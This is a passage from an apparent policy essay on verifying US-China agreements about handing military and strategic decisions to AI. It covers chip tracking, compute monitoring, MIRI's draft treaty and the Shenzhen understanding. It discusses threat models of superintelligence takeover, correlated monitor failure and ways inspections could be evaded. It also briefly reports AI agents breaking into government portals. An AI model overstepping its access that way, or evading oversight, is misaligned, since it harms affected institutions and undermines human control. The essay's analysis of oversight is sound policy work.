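Whether this is worse depends on how far a failure spreads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each country's system has a 20% chance of failing. If the countries hand off separately and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 36%, and the chance that both fail is 4%. If they share one design, there is a 20% chance that both fail, and otherwise neither does. If any failure ruins everyone, the shared design is safer because there is only one chance to fail. If a failure ruins only one country, or the other country's AI can contain it, separate designs leave at least one country intact 96% of the time, compared with 80% for a shared design.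 The shared design's chance of failing would have to drop to 4% to make failure in both countries as unlikely as it is with separate designs.

A takeover by superintelligence would probably spread to other countries, so the danger of a shared mistake isn't a strong reason to prefer a race to superintelligence. That danger matters more for limited handoffs, such as military planning, where one country could see the other's failure in time to avoid repeating it.

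Countries in a race might not have independent systems anyway. If China copies American methods, it also copies their faults and has less time to find them. Plan A would let several companies in different countries reach the same level and have independently trained AIs monitor one another. But it would also make everyone's research public, so companies would probably adopt whichever alignment method looked best. The monitors might then share the faults of the systems they watched. Soares's worry about wrong answers is most serious in this case, because agreement among many experts and AIs would look like confirmation.

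An agreement could reduce the danger by requiring AI systems that differ in training as well as ownership. The countries could also hand decisions to AI at different times, with one going first on a limited matter while the other watched. Neither country would want the other to go first in a race for superintelligence, but each might want the other to be first to accept Plan A's veto over nuclear launches, because that country's own AI might then refuse to fire its weapons.

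## Verification: what one state could check about another's use of AI

An agreement on AI might limit how much computing power a state has, how the state uses it, or who makes the state's decisions. Computing power is the easiest to check, because AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Checking what the chips are doing requires equipment that engineers are still designing. It is hardest to establish whether a person or a machine made a decision, and better equipment may not help much. Plan A and other proposals to slow AI development depend mainly on checking chips and their use, but a coordinated handoff would also need some evidence of who makes the decisions.

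### Counting the chips

Inspectors could ignore most of the world's computers, because companies use specialised chips for advanced AI. One such chip, the H100, costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Replacing an H100 with hundreds of ordinary chips is uneconomic, because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of those used to train the leading models.

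Plan A would trace the specialised chips from the factory to the data centre. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the tracing would work like this:

1. Only a few companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei, design these chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, manufacture them. The two governments would tell them to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check that they did.
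2. To find the chips that already exist, inspectors would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces.
3. They would trace the rest through the customer records of the designers and manufacturers.
4. The owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other country could send auditors.

Auditors wouldn't have to count every chip on each visit. If 1% of a site's declared chips had gone missing, checking 300 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Between visits, timed messages could help confirm a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This works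 only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. A brief by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board (United Nations, 2025) lists the location of computing power, its amount and how much of it is used for training among the things that states could verify now or soon.

The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods could locate 98.5% of existing chips. For a rough comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, twice the 1.5% of chips that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, NVIDIA could find only about 86,000 chips at the sites of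 a Singaporean company that had imported at least 136,000.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the estimate, because many smuggled chips may be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, and an agreement would oblige both governments to help with the search. But the parties are worried about a government that hides chips on purpose, and it would have more ways to do this than a smuggler. Epoch AI guesses that officials and journalists detect only about a quarter of diverted chips. The 98.5% figure therefore seems plausible only if inspectors find most of the chips that the sales records miss.

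An error of this size would not ruin Plan A. By the project's rule, a hidden effort with 3% of the world's computing power would take about 12 years to complete an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take one year, compared with 19 years at 1.5%. The missing chips matter more if a state only wants to run existing models. By Epoch AI's figures, 1.5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 330,000 H100s. A military staff that consults an AI system on its war plans would need only a tiny fraction of that, so even a nearly perfect count of chips reveals little about whether a state has handed its decisions to AI.

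### Six sources of evidence about use

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how one side could check what the other does with its known data centres. They start from confidential declarations, in which each state reports its large groups of AI chips and what it has used them for. An inspector would then have to settle four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
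- Did that work follow the rules, for example by using a model that had passed the required tests?
- Did the declared data centres also do something else?
- Are there undeclared data centres?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, they have about a 40% chance of catching a careful cheat, and adding inspectors at declared sites wouldn't raise it.

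Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle help with all four questions.

| Source | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep signed records of what they did | Early versions are on sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that passes between chips | Designs, with demonstrations still to come |
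| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely and for a reward | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | In use, though its reliability here is unclear |

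The sources are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A state that has found a flaw in a chip, for example, still has to keep its engineers quiet. If three independent sources each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 87.5%. But the sources that states could use soonest all depend on people, and they become less useful when fewer people know the secret or those people are more loyal. A large training project needs many engineers, while a small military unit with one AI system may need only a few people, all sworn to secrecy.

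Some of the technical methods have already been tried. Confidential computing is a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. An inspector could use it to test a model without being able to copy it. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in a pilot of confidential safety tests. Those were willing partners, though, and one of two rival states might not trust the company that makes the chip. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They still expect determined states to be able to get around the technical methods until engineers have built them and tried hard to break them.

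### Running models without training them

Inspectors of Plan A's refitted data centres would have to tell whether anyone was training a model there. Training changes a model's numbers, called parameters, while running a finished model, called inference, doesn't change them. The same chips can do both, so an inspector can't tell which is happening by looking at the chips.

The amount of data moving between chips can help show whether they are training a model or running one. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly send each other large updates to the parameters, while a model answering a question sends out only a little text. If a model had a trillion parameters of one byte each, and an agreement allowed each rack of chips to send only ten million bytes a second, one full update would take more than a day to send. Training normally takes many thousands of updates. The limit would hardly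 affect ordinary chatbot traffic, although it would affect video. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective, so the parties would have to revise it as methods changed.

A more ambitious design would let inspectors check the computations themselves. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that would work in four steps:

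1. Network taps observe the data passing between the servers and calculate a short digital fingerprint of each computation.
2. The inspector receives only the fingerprints. The owner stores the data, and can't alter it later without a mismatch.
3. The inspector picks some computations at random. The owner feeds the stored data for these into an isolated computer, which repeats them.
4. That computer releases only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as "pass" or "fail".

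This is meant to avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because inspectors would learn little beyond whether a state was cheating. Random checks could also detect violations quickly. If one computation in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Because the system would have to screen millions of computations a day, it could detect cheating within even the short lags that the repeated game requires, provided the violation took place at a declared site.

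The same volume of checks would produce false alarms. If a technical fault caused one honest computation in a million to fail to match, an inspector who checked a million a day would get about one false alarm a day. Cankaya points out that treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing them all as faults would give a cheat a ready excuse. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the data centre and partial penalties, though somebody would still have to decide to take each step.

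Nobody has yet shown that Cankaya's system works as a whole. He presents it as a draft for other engineers to criticise, and says it should survive their criticism before anyone tests it in a laboratory. It could in principle use parts already on sale, whereas new chips would take years to design and produce. He wants it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth. It would also need cameras or guards, because he doubts that anyone can make equipment tamper-proof against a capable state in the near future. His separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for demonstrations, starting with a data centre that only runs models. It is unclear whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time.

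Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. Its author had recently recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the work but may be too optimistic. Even that schedule is a problem for Plan A, which stops training for only about six months while the data centres are refitted. The two governments would need to pay for the equipment well before they signed an agreement, or rely at first on cruder measures such as switching machines off and posting guards.

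### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows what a treaty based on such checks might contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at MIRI, where Cankaya also works. Their draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
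|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

This limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took about four and five times as many operations as it allows, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

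A low limit is harder to police. A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would take about 32 years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of them would take 12 days. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the same speed, 2,000 chips running for two months would do about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. Watching only the largest projects is therefore not enough, so the draft requires its members to locate existing chips, bring them together in monitored places and track new ones.

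The hidden chips from the AI Futures Project's estimate would also matter more here. If 330,000 H100s worked together perfectly, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than an hour. Chips hidden in scattered places would work together far less efficiently, but they could run for months or years. A count that misses 1.5% of the world's chips might prevent a rapid intelligence explosion without guaranteeing that nobody exceeds this limit.

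Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A new algorithm could let a developer do more within the limit, or do without the chips that inspectors are tracking. Their draft relies on laws, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban, because a researcher with a new idea may not need a data centre. Even defining the banned research would be hard, and governments could abuse the power to question scientists about their ideas. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more.

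The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, and each could verify compliance independently, partly by using its intelligence agencies to help find chips. But the agreement has to cover other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. They think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will doesn't exist.

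Their colleague Cankaya thinks that knowing the total number of operations, or how they are split between training and running models, is not enough if a treaty also restricts which models a state may use and for what. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty that only bans new models can rely on totals, while one that sets terms for handing decisions to AI has to distinguish between uses of the same model. Like Plan A, Baker and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to make any limit on computing power less effective over time. They think verification can gain time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

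### Opening the research to everyone

Plan A treats research in the opposite way from MIRI's draft. It would require what it calls total research transparency, which would cover training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Trained models and customers' data would stay secret.

Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains why this would make checking easier. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could look to see whether a company was using it. Rules could also be less exact, since outside experts could object if a company broke the spirit of a rule.

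METR's experience shows how much less an outsider can learn by asking. For its report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to design questions in advance and justify each one. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in something other than English, and all four participating companies said theirs didn't, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, the companies could remove information from the report, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss the material. A foreign government's inspectors would presumably meet more resistance, since these companies had volunteered.

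With total transparency, the companies would lose some of their most valuable property and the United States would lose much of its lead, so the author expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. The author thinks evaluators who work inside the companies could achieve a lot.

Openness of this kind would help with some of the handoff terms. A state could learn how its rival's systems were trained and which tests they had passed, and it would be harder for a company to build secret loyalties into a system that an army later relies on. But a defence ministry that uses such a system is a customer, and its data would stay secret, so the public might know exactly how the company made the model without knowing which decisions the ministry lets it make.

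### Why it is hard to see who decides

The methods for checking large data centres mostly don't cover military decisions. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, and note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They also doubt that evidence from staff would be reliable for small deployments, because so few people need to know about them. Cankaya says the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. Even if his system worked perfectly, it would show only what the model received and produced, not how a commander had used its advice.

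Software makes the problem worse because it can change overnight. The difference between a system that recommends targets and one that fires at them may be a single permission. An inspection under a missile treaty can still be informative a month later, because a state needs months or years to build new missiles. But an inspector who confirms that an AI system needs human approval learns very little about whether it will still need approval the next day.

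Secrecy is a greater obstacle to checking how an army makes decisions than to checking a commercial data centre. To show that people make its decisions, an army would have to reveal how it detects an attack, who receives the warning and how long it takes to respond, and a rival could use all of this to plan a first strike. Friedman lists who inspects infrastructure linked to the military among the questions that two rivals would still have to settle. An isolated computer that answers only "pass" or "fail" helps less here than with training runs, because it works by repeating a computation and comparing the results, and nobody can rerun a commander's judgement.

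Finally, approval can be nominal. An officer presses the same button whether they have studied a recommendation or barely glanced at it. Officers may not realize that their own approval is nominal, since automation bias doesn't feel like bias to the person who has it, so even an honest state could give its rival a false assurance.

### What inspectors could check instead

An agreement could regulate things that usually accompany human judgement and are easier to observe than the judgement itself. The following assessments are inferences from how software and military organisations work, not from trials between rival states.

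Logs are the most obvious thing to check. Each record could show what the AI recommended, what else the officer saw, who approved the action, when, and for what stated reason. Fingerprints like those in Cankaya's design would let a state prove later that it hadn't rewritten a record, without handing over its contents at the time. They can't prove that the record was true to begin with or that the state recorded every decision. A log with no refusals is also ambiguous, as with the committee that never objects to its superintelligence. But hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart can be strong evidence that officers weren't reviewing the AI's recommendations.

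A minimum decision time would force the system to wait, perhaps ten minutes, before it could act on a recommendation. Inspectors could examine a physical timer in the launch controls more easily than a line of software. The delay gives an officer the chance to think, though some will let the time pass without thinking. A delay is also unsuitable for missile defence, where ten minutes may be too long, and states would want exemptions for the decisions made under the most pressure.

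Joint exercises could test whether people are able to decide. The organisers could plant errors in the AI's recommendations and count how many the officers catch, or test handback by switching the AI off and seeing whether the staff can still do the work. Officers who catch 2 errors out of 20 aren't exercising much control, even if the rules require it. A state could send its best people or change its procedures for the exercise, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Armies would also hesitate to show a rival how their staff perform under pressure.

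Limits on deployment would keep some AI systems out of some places. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might use chip security features and network taps to confirm that a frontier model stays encrypted except on monitored chips, and so account for all its uses. If that worked, states could keep their most capable models out of command posts. The method wouldn't cover smaller or older models that a state could run elsewhere, which may be good enough to choose targets.

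Physical separation is probably the most promising of these measures, because it comes closest to arms control that has worked before. The launch controls would have no data connection to any AI system, so a person would have to carry the order between them. Inspectors can look for cables and radio equipment, much as inspectors under the INF Treaty looked for missiles. Separation would slow a launch, so a state that feared a surprise attack might refuse it. Separation also would not stop a person from copying out whatever the AI recommends.

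Separation and limits on deployment concern what an AI system can do, so they are checks on trust handoff. Logs, decision times and exercises are attempts to check decision handoff, but they give much weaker evidence. Two rivals could therefore be fairly confident that neither had given AI direct control of its missiles, while knowing little about whether a decision to launch them would rest on human or AI judgement.

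### An agreement that humans approve every major strike

Suppose two states agree to these invented terms. A human officer must approve every missile strike on another country's territory and must have at least ten minutes to decide. No AI system may be connected to the launch controls. Each state sends the other a fingerprint of every approval record and reveals a random sample of the records three months later. Inspectors may visit declared launch sites at short notice and observe two exercises a year.

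| Question | What an inspector could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI system launch the missiles? | Whether there is a connection at a declared site on the day of the visit | What happens at undeclared sites or after the visit |
| Did a person approve the strike? | Whether a sampled record is unaltered and has an officer's authorisation | Whether the record was honest, and whether all strikes have one |
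| Was there time to think? | Whether the timer works and the recorded times fit | Whether the officer used the time |
| Can officers spot a bad recommendation? | How many planted errors they catch in an exercise | How they would do when tired, frightened and at war |
| Who chose the options? | Whether an AI system prepared the briefing, if the record includes it | What the system left out |

The last row is the "epistemic handoff" that a commenter described to Kokotajlo. If an AI system has sorted the intelligence, ruled out most possible responses and presented two, an officer can think hard for ten minutes and still decide very little. The agreement could require officers to have a source of evidence that doesn't pass through the AI, like the ground radar that helped Petrov in 1983. An inspector could confirm that the officers have such a source, but not that they consult it.

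In a long campaign, a state could check a rival's claim that humans approve every strike by comparing the number of strikes with the time the rival's officers have to review them. It could count the strikes without an inspector. Ten officers who each work a 12-hour shift have a total of 7,200 minutes a day. If each strike needs ten minutes of one officer's full attention, they can approve at most 720 a day. If the rival launched 3,000 a day, the officers would have an average of at most 2.4 minutes for each. This check can expose impossible claims of human control but can't confirm plausible ones, and it is useless for a single nuclear strike.

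The agreement would also be weakest in wartime. In peacetime there are no real strikes to sample, so most records would come from exercises. Once a war begins, a state is unlikely to let the enemy's inspectors into its launch sites or to open its records after three months. Access could end even if the parties aren't at war with each other. Russia refused New START inspections while it was fighting Ukraine, which the United States was supporting.

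A state could therefore stop relying on its officers' judgement years before anyone could notice. In the repeated game, the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the cheating is detected within a few periods, so it would do little to prevent this. MACD wouldn't help either, since no government would wreck its economy over a suspicion that foreign officers weren't reading carefully. The ban on connecting AI to the launch controls would still be worth having, because inspectors could check it and it would remove the most direct way for a faulty or misaligned system to start a war.

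For the rest, the agreement would depend on each government wanting its own officers to stay in control. Governments have some reason to want this, and the tests a rival would like to see are also useful at home. A commander who discovers that the staff catch only 2 of 20 planted errors has a problem to fix, whether or not anyone abroad sees the result.

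## What governments have agreed and done up to late 2026

By late 2026, governments had promised several times to keep people in charge of military AI, but none of these promises provided for inspectors. The more detailed ones came from groups of states that did not include China. The United States and China also made promises to each other, but these were a sentence or two long, and only the United States has described the broadest one.

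### Declarations and votes

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and published the final text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and it isn't legally binding. The endorsing states pledge to test military AI systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These pledges cover parts of three handoff terms (the tests, the veto and the way back), but they don't reserve any particular decision for humans. The final text dropped the February version's commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

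When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It covers only that decision, which is probably the one both leaders least wanted to hand over. It doesn't cover the systems that would warn them of an attack, so they could still rely on AI to judge whether one was under way.

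At the United Nations, the United States has gone from supporting resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them, while China has continued to abstain. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against and China abstained. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia among the five that voted against, and China abstained again. The committee also approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it. Their opposition suggests that nuclear powers don't want other states to write the rules for them. It doesn't mean that they want machines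 to launch their missiles, and the United States said in 2022 that humans would stay involved in any such decision.

At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles for responsible use. The United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The Netherlands signed anyway, so his remark is a better account of the pressure he felt than of why the United States and China refused.

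UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) that he said in November that such weapons were politically unacceptable and that states must ban their use and distribution. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed limits since 2014 and scheduled a review conference for that November. They decide by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block a ban there.

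### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation a few days later. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes plans for a first session before Xi's return visit.

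The US and Chinese governments did not always interpret their agreements the same way. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts of the Beijing summit. Both claimed to have achieved stability, but Washington presented it as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. She calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

In September the American and Chinese governments published nearly identical texts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's version alongside the American one. The main difference is that the Chinese text refers to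 AI and the American text to "super intelligence".

InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify a call and what each side would have to share. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* still expected the two sides to settle the details over the following days.

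A channel like this is most useful for accidents. Veja mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government web pages. If similar agents broke into a Chinese ministry, an early call from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel wouldn't help detect deliberate cheating any sooner, because a state that secretly delegates more than it has agreed to has no reason to report itself. It might still save an agreement by helping each side tell an accident from a breach, if they believe each other's explanations.

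Scholars at Fudan University, citing Reuters, say that the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks, whereas diplomacy and scientific exchange shaped the 2024 round. Trade negotiators meet often, which makes their channel fairly stable. Because of their role, the scholars expect the talks to focus more on export controls and the governance of AI models. Neither topic covers who makes military decisions, and the officials who could answer that question work in other ministries.

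Trump also seemed unenthusiastic. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the visit, Trump tells reporters that China wants to stop American progress because the United States is far ahead, and that the United States will stay ahead. He calls the talks on AI lengthy, then says they didn't spend much time on the subject.

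### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, set out what he wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command of the technology. Nine days later, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

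On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

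Trump's own descriptions were looser than Bessent's. *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi thought at least some minimal limits on AI would be good. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. Frudd (2026), a reporter for the Epoch Times, writes that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulation, though he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In his speech at the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These remarks are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but not to a deal with one rival. None of them includes the specific promise about military decisions that Bessent described.

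The Chinese account is even more general. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. They also report that Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but they mention no rule about military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes the same remarks by Xi in English. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from volny.centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account also names no limits on military systems.

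This omission is some evidence that Beijing considers the Shenzhen understanding less firm or hasn't accepted Bessent's wording, since it did publish the nuclear statement of 2024 and the dialogue text of September. But it isn't a denial. Official accounts of such meetings are selective, and Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include military decisions. The most likely explanation seems to be that the two leaders shared a general attitude, and that Bessent's summary was more exact than their conversation.

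News from the following two weeks doesn't settle the matter. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that contacts between the two armed forces were growing. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. Such groups would be a sensible place to work out what counts as a major military action, but their record suggests that it would take a while. Beijing revealed in September that the two sides were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents, and they were still working on it in late November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

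### What the understanding would fix

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, and each would allow different things. In the first, a human is "involved" in every military decision that AI makes. This covers small decisions as well as large ones, but it assumes the AI makes them. An officer who approves every recommendation after a two-second look is involved, so this version would allow AI to make every decision under nominal human control.

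In the second version, AI must not be autonomous in major military actions. This is stricter about what the human does, but it covers only major actions. In the third, which he gave when CNBC asked about competition with China, neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved. This applies only to the launch. The third version would permit a president to approve an air campaign and an AI system to then pick 2,000 targets over the next week and order the strikes. The second might forbid this, depending on whether the campaign counts as one action or 2,000. volny.centrum.cz raises the same question of whether one approval would be enough for the whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

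The table compares Bessent's account with the terms that a coordinated handoff would need.

| Handoff term | What his account fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI may not act alone in major military actions | What "major" means, and whether the rule covers warnings and planning |
| Systems | Nothing beyond the word "SI" | Whether older automated systems count |
| Tests | Nothing | Whether the dialogue on testing will lead to a shared standard |
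| Veto | A human must be involved | Who that is, how long they have and what they see |
| Pace | Nothing | Whether either side may widen AI's role before the other |
| Way back | Nothing | Who can return a decision to people, and whether their staff could still make it |

The understanding therefore partly settles two of the six terms. It also has no provision for transparency, since, as TechRadar notes, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

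The two governments may not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean that a person approves each attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China described autonomous weapons very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, can't be switched off once started and change their own behaviour by learning. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing if it applied that definition to the Shenzhen understanding.

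An agreement can be easy to keep because it forbids only what neither side wants to do. Probably neither government was planning to let software start a major war without telling anyone. In the repeated game, keeping such a promise doesn't show a rival that a state can resist temptation, because there was none. Still, the understanding covers far more decisions than the nuclear statement of 2024, though in a weaker form, and officials on both sides could use it as a mandate to negotiate definitions.

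The United States could go further through domestic law without waiting for China. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills. According to Frudd, they are intended to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces and to protect human skills as AI spreads. The second aim bears directly on handback, which no agreement between the United States and China mentions. Congress had passed neither bill by late November.

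### Whether fear of a rival drives delegation

Both countries were meanwhile giving AI a larger military role. On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit, Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Frudd, its purpose is to expand the use of AI and drones in the armed forces. Creating the command doesn't by itself hand any decision to AI. It could strengthen human control if it wrote common rules for systems that each service now uses in its own way. But it will also have a lasting incentive to find more uses for autonomous systems.

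The Pentagon's Replicator programme offers better evidence that competition with a rival was a motive. When the programme was announced in August 2023, the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, said that its thousands of cheap autonomous systems would help to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater number of ships, missiles and people. However, the decisions left to these systems were mostly about flight and navigation, and the Pentagon's directive on human judgement still applied.

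Hegseth went further in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy. He described military AI as a race and told his department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. This turns the reasoning behind race-driven delegation into policy. In the terms of the worked example, he believes either that p is low or that the first-mover advantage is large enough to outweigh it. The memorandum doesn't show that any commander gave up a decision because of it, and a department of that size often carries out such instructions slowly or only in part.

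The evidence for China is thinner and comes mostly from public doctrine. A 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was approaching, accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, and warned of a growing technological gap. The paper plainly expresses fear, but it also explains why the armed forces need to modernise. Kitsch Liao may well be right that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, but AI could do that either by giving a human commander maps and summaries more quickly or by replacing the commander.

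Both governments have other reasons to delegate. Drones that choose their own path keep flying when the enemy jams their radio link, and software is cheaper than staff. Even an army with no rival in AI would want some of these benefits. To show that fear of a rival drove a decision to delegate, a historian would need a decision that people used to make, the date a machine took it over, and records in which officials gave the rival as their reason. The first documents on Eisenhower's nuclear weapons instructions came out about 40 years after he gave them. The public record on AI so far shows fear of a rival and spending, but no such decision.

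Each side also flatters itself by attributing the other's interest in talks to fear, without showing that the other is afraid. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it was afraid of losing its lead. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. In September, Trump said that China wanted to talk because it was behind.

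### Winning and tightening the chip limits

American officials have tried to separate the understanding on military AI from the race to build the best systems. Bessent told CNBC that the two were very different and that a promise to keep humans involved had nothing to do with competition. He said the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay ahead because its laboratories provided the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump was blunter about the race, saying "whoever wins SI wins" at his press conference.

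The separation is hard to maintain. A government that believes the winner takes everything has strong reason to let AI systems do more of the research and planning, and to suspect that its rival is doing so. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are less willing to pause when the winner's advantage is larger. A leader who publicly says that the winner takes everything also tells the other side what to expect from him.

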